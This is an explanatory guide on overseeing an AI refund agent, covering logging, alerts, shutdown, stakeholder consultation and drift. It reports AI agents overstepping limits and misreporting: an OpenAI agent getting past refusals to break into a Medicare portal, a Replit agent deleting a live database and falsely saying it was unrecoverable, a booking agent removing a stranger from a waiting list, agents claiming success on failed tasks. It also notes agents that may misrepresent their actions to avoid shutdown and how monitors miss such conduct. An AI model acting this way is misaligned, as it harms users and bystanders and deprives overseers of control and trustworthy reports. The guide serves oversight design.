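Checking one refund an hour would reveal this fault. If the fault affected only one refund in twenty, a monitor who checked ten random refunds an hour would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding a bad one each hour. It would take her two and a half hours on average, and by then the agent would have overpaid about eight customers. For even rarer faults, the average number of overpaid customers stays close to seven, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but affects fewer customers each hour. This assumes that she recognises every bad refund she checks.

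### What to log

IMDA advises organisations to decide first what they want the logs for. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task, repairing it later and auditing it all need different records. Payments and changes to databases should come first. Take the customer who complained about a $40 kettle and got a $90 refund for her coffee machine. To explain that mistake, the shop would need five things:

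| What to log | In this case | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The customer's message and the versions of the prompt and returns policy | Whether someone told the agent the wrong thing |
| Tool calls | The order search and the two orders it returned | Whether the agent had the right information |
| Approvals | None, because the refund was below $100 | Whether a person accepted the payment |
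| Results | The payment system's confirmation of $90 | What actually happened to the money |
| Identity | The refund agent's own key and the customer it was serving | Who acted, and with whose permission |

Each entry also needs a time and a case number, so that someone can put entries from different systems in order.

Even with logs, it may be unclear who was responsible for a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may start secondary tasks, create further agents or pass work down a long chain without the operators seeing it. Tools can also act outside the part of the system that the logs cover. The agencies recommend one shared log of everything that passes between agents, and readable records of what each tool returned. They also want organisations to state in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, because even a complete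 log doesn't settle who must answer for a mistake.

The agencies ask for comprehensive logs, including the agent's internal processes, but warn that much of this material is repetitive and makes the useful signals hard to find. If each request creates 15 log entries, the shop collects 30,000 a day. It could keep full details of every payment and a short entry for each order the agent opens. It shouldn't drop the short entries, because they would show whether the agent had been reading other customers' orders. The logs will also contain addresses and photographs, so only people who need the logs should have access to them.

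### Protecting the logs

An agent that can change its own log can hide a mistake, even if it is only following an instruction, as the update agent was when it deleted the firewall logs. The agencies would therefore give agents no write access to logs and hold every request to delete records until a person approves it. The shop's order database, payment system and email server should write the log entries, not the agent.

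An employee with access to the log server could still alter an entry. A hash chain makes this visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and even a tiny change in the text gives a different code. For each entry, the system stores a hash of the entry joined to the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

If someone changes $90 to $40 in entry 500, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash too, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. They could recalculate all the hashes, so the system should send the latest hash to internal audit every hour. A rewritten log won't match those copies.

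A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. Monitors have to compare the log with an independent record to find one. If the bank lists 1,604 automatic refunds for a day and the log lists 1,600, the four extra refunds need an explanation.

### Three kinds of alert

Nobody can read 30,000 entries a day, so software must pick out the ones that need attention. The simplest method is a fixed threshold. IMDA's examples are an attempt at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. The shop could send an alert whenever the payment system refuses two requests from the agent within ten minutes. Thresholds are easy to test and explain, but they miss activity just below the limit. A fraudster who knows that the alert starts at five refunds a month will claim four. Thresholds also go out of date. One that works in March may trigger alerts all day after Christmas.

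Other alerts go off when activity departs from the normal pattern the software has learned. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the number per hour is the square root of the average. For an average of 67 refunds an hour, that is about 8. An alert set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 92 refunds an hour, which would happen by chance about once every three weeks.

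If a fault raises the average to 80 refunds an hour, the hourly count will reach 92 in only about one hour in ten. Over a whole day, though, the agent would pay about 1,920 refunds. The daily alert goes off at 1,720 (1,600 plus three times 40), so it would almost certainly catch the fault, but a day late. The shop should run both the hourly and daily alerts. Real customers write more in the evening than at dawn, so the shop should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

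A pattern alert detects only changes in what it measures. The $10 mistake doesn't change the number of refunds, so the shop also has to compare each refund with the price the customer paid. A fault present from the first day looks normal, and the software may come to treat a slowly growing fault as normal too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that these systems can miss an attacker who has stolen a trusted agent's identity, because the systems are tuned to normal behaviour and the attacker's actions may look ordinary.

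The last method is to have a second model monitor the agent. The second model can judge things that no simple rule covers, such as whether a photograph shows the product that the agent is refunding. But it can make the same mistakes as the agent. If each misses 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. If both are built on the same underlying model and misread the same blurred photographs, they may still miss nearly 10%. A malicious message that fools the agent may also fool the second model.

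False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 16 of the 1,600 refunds are wrong, and the second model flags 90% of those and 3% of the correct ones. The monitors then get about 62 alerts a day, only 14 of them real. Checking them at five minutes each takes more than five hours, and monitors tire of false alarms just as approvers tire of requests. Raising the threshold for an alert saves time but lets more errors through. The shop can limit the second model's alerts to larger sums and messages that may mention an injury.

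### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

An agent's written reasoning may not give the real cause of its action, because the model produces it in much the same way as a letter to a customer. The agent might write that it paid in full because the photograph shows a crack, when the real cause was the customer's angry tone. Monitors will be tempted to read this reasoning because it is in plain language and often looks sensible.

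The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend alerts for when an agent's actions differ from what it said it would do. These alerts would catch an agent that announces a $40 refund and pays $90, but not the angry customer's refund, because the explanation and the payment match.

A tester can check the explanation by running the claim again several times without the photograph. If the agent still pays in full, the photograph can't have been decisive. She can then put the photograph back and test a calmer version of the message. The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it helps her decide what to test first.

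### Matching the response to the alert

An alert is of little use if nobody knows what to do about it. IMDA suggests reviewing less urgent alerts at a set time, halting the agent for more serious ones until a person has assessed them, and shutting it down, with a fallback, after a catastrophic fault or attack. The shop could apply this as follows:

| Response | Example | Who may order it | If nobody can be reached |
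|---|---|---|---|
| Review later | A customer's fifth refund this month | The alert system, which adds the case to a list | The case waits until the next working day |
| Pause until a person has looked | More than 92 refunds in an hour | The payment system automatically, the monitor or security | Payments stay blocked |
| Shut down and work by hand | The agent opens strangers' orders, or someone has altered the logs | The monitor or security | The system withdraws the agent's keys and tells customers about the delay |

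The owner decides when the agent restarts.

A stop has to work even if the model doesn't follow the instruction to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and a model may also misread the instruction. The monitor's button should therefore block the agent's key in the payment system and the order database. Designers also have to plan for requests that a stop leaves half finished. If the button takes effect after the payment but before the email, an employee has to tell the customer about the payment, or the customer may claim again.

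While the agent is paused, about 83 requests pile up each hour, or 667 in an eight-hour night. Employees would need 56 hours to clear them at five minutes each. The agencies recommend designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail. If only the payments are wrong, the agent could go on acknowledging claims and collecting photographs while employees calculate the refunds, but it has to stop completely if it has been reading other customers' orders.

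The monitor on duty may not answer the phone at three in the morning. The agencies advise that agents should by default stop and refer to a person when they are unsure. For the shop, this could mean that a serious alert rings the monitor, then her deputy, and automatically blocks all payments if neither responds within ten minutes. The agent makes about 11 refunds in that time. Some alerts will be false, and several hundred customers will then get their money in the morning instead of overnight, but the shop can repair that delay more easily than several hundred wrong payments.

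The shop should test this at an inconvenient hour. A drill on a weekday morning will show that the button works, but not whether the list still has the phone number of someone who has left.

### The incident procedure

Suppose a monitor notices the $10 mistake after an hour. The shop then takes six steps:

1. Stop the payments. The monitor blocks them, and employees take over the urgent claims.
2. Preserve the records. Someone copies the logs, the prompt, the price list and the version of the model before anyone repairs anything, because a repair may overwrite the evidence.
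3. Undo the damage. The shop uses the logs to find the 67 customers. It could ask each of them for $10 back, but that would bring in at most $670 and annoy all of them, so it may prefer to accept the loss. If the agent had paid too little, the shop should send the difference at once.
4. Notify people. The owner, the executive and internal audit hear at the same time. Customers hear if the mistake affects them, and so does a supplier whose product may be involved. If personal data has leaked, the law may require notice to the authorities.
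5. Find the cause. Designers repeat some of the claims with the old and new price lists.
6. Correct it. The shop could have the payment system reject any refund larger than what the customer paid for the product, which would also stop similar mistakes with other causes.

The steps can overlap. In particular, the shop shouldn't wait until it understands everything before it notifies customers. It can't undo the leak of an address, but a customer who hears about it early can take precautions.

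For the fifth step, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method that looks for causes in the whole system. In the shop, an investigator who found that the agent had used the wrong price would also ask why the price list had no column for the sale price, why the payment system accepted the amount, and why nobody had tested a refund during a sale.

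### The Medicare portal: found late and reported later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending for an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister released on 23 November.

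| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in San Francisco) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
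| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

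The agent was refused repeatedly before it found a way around the blocks, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Repeated refusals are easy to catch with a fixed threshold, but OpenAI found the breach weeks later, in a review of billions of earlier runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In the shop, 54 days would mean 86,400 automatic refunds.

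The government also missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese announced an investigation into why government systems had failed to detect it. On 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare breach and before anyone in the government knew about it, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice prompted by the Hugging Face attack. It recommended live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and ways to halt an agent.

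OpenAI could search for the incident only because it had kept records of its old runs. Services Australia went through its own logs in September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI admitted. If Services Australia had deleted those logs after 60 days, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

OpenAI took another 29 days to give notice after it recorded the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking matters because a false report wastes other people's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, since Services Australia had to confirm the weakness for itself anyway.

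The email also went to an inbox where members of the public report security problems, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. Telephoning as well would have been safer. The agency then needed four more days, including a weekend, to confirm the weakness and close the portal. It can't shut down a public service whenever a stranger sends a warning, but taking a statistics site offline while staff investigated would have done little harm.

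Services Australia rated the impact as "low", which was fair as far as the data was concerned. But the rating was a less suitable guide to urgency, because an outside agent had been running instructions on a government server. The shop should likewise investigate if its agent tries and fails to change its own permissions, even if no customer has lost anything. The six cyber agencies recommend giving priority to cases where a safeguard has blocked an action.

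In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), he also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. The inquiry has called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The minister responsible for the old portal has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

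On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, which is weaker than some headlines suggest. The government released the recommendations without the review's findings, so outsiders still can't tell why its systems missed the agent.

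### The deleted Replit database

The other case was obvious almost at once. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

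The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand and perhaps overwritten something he needed. The person responsible for recovery should therefore check the backups directly, and the agent shouldn't have permission to delete them.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. These fixes are better than a more strongly worded instruction, because Lemkin had already told the agent not to change anything.

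## Involving the people whom the agent affects

The people an agent affects include those who don't use it. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database containing records on executives, most of whom had probably never heard of the agent. Before something goes wrong, an organisation has to work out whom its agent could affect, because some of those people will never learn that an agent was involved.

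### The stranger on the gym's waiting list

In the Australian gym case from August 2026, the agent affected a stranger on a waiting list. A man identified only as Andrew had asked the AI assistant OpenClaw to book his morning classes. According to Information Age, the agent got around the gym's rules and reserved places months ahead. Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew to third.

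Andrew told the AI assistant to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* reports that the stranger would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue, and that nothing suggests anyone told them why they had lost their place.

The gym's software didn't check who was cancelling whose place, so an access rule could have prevented this. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when it may deal with other companies' services or with other users. But approval would have protected the stranger only if the request had mentioned them, because most people would agree to "Move you up the list?" but hesitate at "Remove the person in first place?"

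The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it. Even if he exaggerated, the problem is clear in a waiting list, where nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down or leaves.

### How to list the people affected

The easiest way to list the people an agent affects is to go through its tools one at a time. For each tool, the owner can ask whose information the agent reads, whose money or reputation its actions affect, who receives its messages, who used to do the work, and who has to fix its mistakes. If the agent hands out anything scarce, the owner should also ask who gets less when the user gets more.

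In the shop, the agent's use of the payment tool can affect the buyer and anyone who received the kettle as a gift. Its use of the delivery record can affect the driver, whose employer may blame him for the cracked lid. The gift recipient and the driver can be affected without ever writing to the agent. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) calls people with such indirect connections to AI "secondary stakeholders" and notes that they aren't obvious participants when designers decide whom to involve.

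The shop can reasonably limit the list to people who could lose money, work or privacy because of a single mistake. Every refund slightly affects the prices that other customers pay, so a list of everyone affected could be endless.

### Whom to ask, and when

The shop should ask employees before it chooses the agent's tasks, because later they can only suggest adjustments. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a Scandinavian manufacturing project in which workers rejected augmented reality glasses, which display information over what the wearer sees. The developers switched to a display on the table surface. An employer that bought the glasses before asking would have paid for equipment its workers didn't want. The timing matters in the same way for AI agents, although the glasses weren't one.

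In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs after introducing a "voice bot", which sorts incoming calls and is much simpler than most agents. The bank claimed that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, but employees reported rising workloads. It later conceded that calls had risen and that team leaders were answering phones, as the Augusta-Margaret River Times reports, citing the Australian Financial Review. The bank kept the jobs and told Information Age that its decision had been wrong. A few conversations with the employees who answered the phones would probably have revealed the problem before the announcement.

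Where the law requires an employer to inform workers, an announcement may be enough to comply, but it won't produce this kind of information.

Customers and front-line workers can contribute most during a trial, when they have something to react to. The shop could ask customers whether they understood the agent's reply and knew how to reach a person. It could ask employees which cases the agent passed to them without enough evidence.

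Once the agent is in full use, people who complain can explain what it got wrong and what evidence it ignored. The complaint form has to work for people who never used the agent, such as a driver, who has no customer account, or someone who was given a kettle and may not have the order number.

### Which tasks workers want agents to do

*Future of Work with AI Agents*, a survey by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), can give the shop some idea of what its employees might say. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs, on a scale from 1 to 5, by how much they wanted AI to do each task completely. Before answering, they had to consider how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well agents could do the same tasks.

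Workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, but reached 4 for only about 7%. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks.

| Task | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Tax preparers: schedule appointments | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks: correct earlier mistakes in pay | 4.60 |
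| Online merchants: maintain a database of customer accounts | 4.50 |
| Ticket agents and travel clerks: tell customers about changes or confirm bookings | 1.67 |
| Editors: write articles and other text | 1.60 |
| Ticket agents and travel clerks: trace customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

Correcting someone's pay is a bit like calculating a refund, and tracing lost baggage is a bit like helping a customer whose wedding present arrived broken. The shop's employees may therefore be happy to let the agent calculate refunds but want to keep helping upset customers themselves.

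For 47.5% of tasks, workers also wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on only 26.9%. The ratings don't show why workers wanted more involvement. They may be protecting their jobs, or they may know about difficulties that the experts have missed. Shao and colleagues advise caution with the almost one-third of tasks that the experts thought agents could do but workers didn't want to hand over.

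The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because people who do the same task often disagree about whether they want to keep it. After Shao and colleagues allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. The figure rose to about 40% among 238 tasks with a clearer pattern, but the researchers had selected these tasks for agreement among workers, which makes the higher figure less reassuring. Each task also had no more than about eight ratings on average, so the perfect score for scheduling appointments may come from a handful of people.

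Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have hidden their real views because they feared losing their jobs or being watched. That risk is greater when the employer asks the questions. The shop could have someone outside the company collect the answers and remove the names. It should ask again after the trial, because agents have improved a lot since early 2025 and few employees will have used one like this before.

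### Comparing the methods

The costs below are invented estimates for the shop.

| Method | Likely cost | What it can change | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 24 hours for twelve one-hour interviews, counting both people's time | Whether to use an agent, and for which tasks | People who don't want to be interviewed |
| Worker panel | 12 hours for eight employees to meet for 90 minutes | Tasks, checkpoints and workload | Customers, and employees who won't criticise a manager's plan |
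| Trial with feedback | 40 minutes a day to read 20 replies | Wording, evidence and when a person takes over | People who never use the agent |
| Complaints and appeals | 2 hours 40 minutes a day, if 1% of 1,600 customers appeal and each case takes ten minutes | A single refund, and later perhaps the rule behind it | People who don't know what happened |

Interviews and panels cost the most per person, but they are the only methods here that can stop a bad idea before anyone builds it. A complaint can correct a refund the same day, but it would not have helped the person on the gym's waiting list, who apparently never heard about the agent. Any organisation that relies on appeals therefore has to tell people about decisions that affect them.

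A small workshop can be enough to start with. For *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), researchers held two 90-minute workshops with social service agencies before designing a tool with them, and later met staff in groups of two to four. They also asked senior workers what they thought of newcomers having such a tool. The shop could ask its experienced employees the same question, because new approvers may never learn to judge a refund themselves. *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026) also used a workshop, to collect the needs, expectations and worries of users and specialists.

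Finding participants takes time too. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) invited 36 people who had already expressed interest, and 12 took part. People with little free time are the most likely to drop out. In the Scandinavian factory project, staff shortages made it hard to get workers' time. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) encourages companies to pay outside participants. The shop should pay its outside participants and hold its worker panel during paid hours.

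### How much difference it makes

Consulting the people an agent affects could plausibly make the agent better, but there is little direct evidence that it does. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that front-line users can improve a system's performance and reveal risks that developers miss, but adds that most such efforts are limited in scope. *Participatory AI* concludes from case studies that involving workers early reduces later costs, but case studies can't show what the same projects would have cost without the workers' help.

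There is even less research on agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and classed only one as empirical.

Involving people in an agent's design can make them trust it too much. In Fell's study, 12 participants each helped design an agent to represent their household energy preferences. They corrected its description of them and tested its answers in an interview. Most came to feel that it represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when participants and agents then separately answered the same questions about five situations, such as when to charge an electric car, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the participants and much more similar to one another.

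The study was small and had no group that received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't show how much of the trust came from taking part. The shop still has to check the refunds, because a satisfied panel doesn't prove that the refund agent works.

Fell's results are also a reason not to ask a language model to play the customers, although that would be far cheaper than interviewing them. If agents differ from the people who helped to describe them, a model with no information from the shop's customers will probably match them no better. The model could help the owner think of questions, but the customers need to answer them.

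### When consultation is only for show

An organisation can also consult people with no intention of listening, which critics call participation-washing. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes it as inviting people to take part without giving them real decision-making power or following up, and *ONION* (2025) cites a warning about companies that do it to satisfy legal or public relations needs.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It uses Arnstein's ladder, a scale of citizen participation that runs from managing people's dissent to sharing power with them. User surveys and one-off consultations count as tokenism, in the middle of the ladder, unless people gain an enforceable right to influence the result. Nearly every method in the table above would therefore be tokenism. That seems too harsh for a refund agent, since a blind customer benefits if the shop accepts her description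 of the damage, even if she has no right to insist on it. The paper is still right that people without such a right can be ignored, as the shop could have ignored her.

A simpler test is whether a decision changed and whether the organisation told people why. The factory example meets the first condition, because the developers built something else after the workers rejected the glasses.

A much larger consultation on agents is harder to judge. It involved 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025, and was organised by Stanford University with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal, DoorDash, Oracle and Cohere. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that participants questioned experts, discussed the issues in small groups and received briefing materials that outside groups had checked for balance. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical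 and financial ones, but became more open to these if, for example, a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

The forum was good research into what people think after they have learned about a subject. But neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary names a product decision that changed as a result. Until the companies name one, the forum is weak evidence that the public influenced their decisions.

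An honest consultation can leave a plan unchanged, for instance because most people liked it. The owner should therefore write down beforehand which decision is open and what kind of answer would change it. Afterwards, she should tell participants what she changed, what she left alone and why. If no answer could change the decision, she should announce it rather than take up people's time with a consultation.

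*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a record that would make this easier to check. The record links each contribution to the change it caused and to a test anyone can repeat on later versions. In the shop, it might begin with the blind customer's complaint, continue with the new rule that a description can replace a photograph, and end with a test claim without a photograph. If a later version of the agent refuses that claim, the shop will know it has broken its promise. Mushkani drew the idea from the documents of four urban AI projects, which mostly described participation in ordinary prose. He hasn't yet tested the record in real use.

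### When the organisation's values conflict with other people's interests

Even a sincere consultation can end in disagreement. Suppose the shop wants to use the agent's refund records to identify careless delivery drivers, because it wants products to arrive undamaged. The drivers object that the agent pays small claims without finding out who broke the product, so a driver could lose work over a kettle that was already cracked when it left the warehouse.

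The executive should decide, because she is accountable for the mandate. If the owner decided alone, she might improve her own results at the drivers' expense. A vote would be unfair too, because the shop has far more customers than drivers, and customers would lose nothing by outvoting them. The executive should give the drivers her reasons in writing, including her answer to their objection.

She would still be judging a dispute in which her own company has an interest. The law limits her choice, because the shop must obey rules on discrimination, employment and personal data whatever its values. But the law doesn't always help the person who lost out. According to IBTimes UK, the Australian offences that might cover the gym case all require proof that someone knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked for a better place in the queue. No charges have been reported,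 and a conviction wouldn't have restored the stranger's place.

An appeal can sometimes do that. A gym employee who could see the cancellation could have put the stranger back at the top of the list. In the shop, a driver could ask a manager outside the refund team to examine the photograph before the claim counts against him. The manager must have the authority to reverse the decision and no stake in the result.

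Sometimes people need help from outside the organisation. In the Commonwealth Bank case, the union accused the bank of not being open about call volumes and took the dispute to the workplace relations tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The bank then apologised and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", quoted in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. It's hard to tell how much the tribunal case contributed to this, because the bank was already paying for overtime. But individual employees would have found it much harder to challenge the bank's figures.

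*The Right to AI* goes further and argues that communities should define AI's priorities, limits and uses themselves. It accepts that the need for technical oversight or legal accountability may restrict this in high-stakes areas. Full control would be hard to justify in the shop, because customers who set the refund policy wouldn't have to pay for the refunds. Mushkani's suggestion of letting authorised representatives pause a particular function within agreed limits is more practical. The drivers' representative, for example, could stop the shop from using refund records against drivers until the executive had replied.

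### Five questions about the refund agent

For the invented refund agent, the shop could start by asking each of five groups one question about a line of the mandate that the owner is willing to change.

| Affected group | Question | Line of the mandate that could change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who claim refunds | When would you want a person to decide? | Passed to a person: the shop could add any refusal that the customer disputes |
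| Customers who can't photograph the damage | What other evidence could you give us? | Fairness: a description could count as equal evidence |
| People who received the product as a gift | What should happen if the product is broken? | Never: the shop could allow an exception to paying only the original buyer |
| Customer service employees | Which claims would you rather keep? | Alone: the agent could stop handling some claims below $100 |
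| Delivery drivers | What does the delivery record fail to show? | Data: the agent could use the record for dates but not to decide who caused the damage |

Gift recipients will be the hardest to reach, because the shop often doesn't know who they are. It could ask employees about recent cases, or put the question on the page where people report a broken product. Many recipients would probably prefer a replacement to a refund, which would go to the giver and reveal that the gift arrived broken. The agent can't send replacements, so the shop would have to give it another tool and test that too, or pass these claims to an employee.

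## Reviewing and changing agents so that they keep to the organisation's values

If the shop gives its refund agent a tool for sending replacements, somebody has chosen that change and can test it first. But the agent may also start to behave differently, or stop fitting its task, without anyone at the shop changing it. Engineers call this drift, and it means that an agent that met its mandate at release can break it six months later.

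### How agents drift

The supplier may update the model, or a tool may change while the agent's memory still describes the old version. Customers may write about new products or discover which phrases get them a refund. The shop may also change its own rules. If it extends the return period from 30 days to 60, an agent that behaves as before will refuse valid claims.

A model can change a lot under the same name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared how ChatGPT-5 behaved in mid-August and early October 2025, using the version OpenAI offers to programmers. In each of 14 conversations, another model spent 20 turns playing a user with, for example, delusions or a conspiracy theory. GPT-5 graded each reply for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user, and harmful behaviour, such as flattery. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as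 much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o hardly changed in the same comparison, so the grading probably didn't cause the difference.

This change was an improvement, and the shop can't use conversations about delusions to predict how its refunds would change. But anyone who relied on the August tests in October would have been badly wrong. The word "latest" in the model's full name, gpt-5-chat-latest, is at least a sign that the model may change.

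A fixed model version is safer, if the supplier offers one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers publish. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that customers can use to stay on exactly the same model. Only two published a list of which version each general name currently refers to. The study scored public information, so it doesn't show how often providers make unannounced changes. A provider can also change the filters and hidden instructions around a fixed version. Six of the nine have terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it, so the shop should check that it may run its own tests.

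To save money, the shop might also switch the agent to another model while keeping its instructions and memory. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how such a swap affects an agent's compliance with rules. They gave three models the same instructions, the same memories of resisting pressure and 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from 12 regulated fields. In some, a manager pressed the agent to break a rule. The three models complied in 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of cases. Two of the three possible swaps changed the rate by more than chance would easily explain. The changes were 3.3 and 2.5 points, and the smaller one only barely met that standard.

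All three models promised to comply in every run before they saw the dilemmas, so the owner cannot find out whether a new model will follow the rules by asking it. The added instructions and memories raised one model's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two, so instructions that work well with one model may have little effect on its replacement.

Memory can do more harm than good when a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models two similar tasks in a row, such as scheduling meetings, and sometimes changed a detail of the tool in between without announcing it. For example, the tool might start counting durations in seconds instead of minutes. When the documentation didn't explain such details, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 100% for agents with experience of the current tool and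 23% for agents with experience of the old one. Even with complete documentation, outdated experience cut success to between 26% and 49%. In 347 of these 348 failures, the agent reported that it had done the task.

If the shop's payment system switched from dollars to cents, an agent that remembered entering 40 for a $40 kettle could refund 40 cents and tell the customer that everything was settled. Announcing the change barely helped the agents in the experiment. Having them check the result afterwards helped, but required more than twice as many model calls. The shop could also delete the agent's memories of a tool whenever it changes.

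Routine memory maintenance is another risk. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse after its memory was condensed.

### Telling drift from chance

After an update, the shop can give the old and new versions the same 500 claims and count how many outcomes differ. *RADE* (2026) defines this share as

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with claim *x*, such as pay, refuse or pass it to a person. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the new version may be right where the old one was wrong, but it shows the designers which claims to read. They also need to compare the amounts, since a refund that rises from $40 to $90 is still a payment.

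Some outcomes will differ between runs even if the agent hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore compares a model with itself first. It cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the outputs of unchanged versions differed between runs at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At 7%, 35 of the shop's 500 outcomes would differ without any update. If 38 differ after an update, that is almost no evidence of a change, but 90 would show that something has changed.

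Kaplan also wants testers to state how large a change they could have missed. Even if none of the 500 outcomes differs, the rule of three allows for a change in up to about 0.6% of all outcomes, or about ten of the 1,600 refunds the agent handles alone each day.

The model's settings can also affect its answers. Kaplan deliberately trained two small models on harmful medical advice, one of which could reason step by step before answering. That model's answers looked normal with reasoning switched on, even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful, but had clearly shifted with reasoning switched off. If somebody shortens the refund agent's reasoning to save money, the shop should repeat its tests.

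Reviewers can't tell from old claims whether customers have changed. *RADE* calls for new cases alongside the fixed set, and Digital Watch reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends monitoring changes in the operating environment.

### The feedback loop

Tests find only the problems that designers have thought of, so the shop also needs to review the agent's everyday work, perhaps once a month. The owner starts by collecting overrides, complaints, alerts and a random sample of finished refunds to audit. Only the random sample can show how often the agent is wrong overall, because overrides cover only the refunds that need approval, complaints come mostly from customers who got too little, and alerts depend on what the software measures.

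Next, she sorts the cases by cause. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how a customer support project did this. Assessors commented on 674 answers from an agent. The researchers grouped the comments by type of error, dropped matters of taste such as greetings, and wrote 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept a check only if the agent failed it more than 5% of the time and clearly more often than human employees did.

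Comparing the agent with employees helps separate the agent's faults from difficulties in the task. However, the shop shouldn't apply the 5% minimum to rare but serious mistakes, such as careless replies to injured customers.

The owner can then decide what to change.

| What the cases show | What to change |
|---|---|
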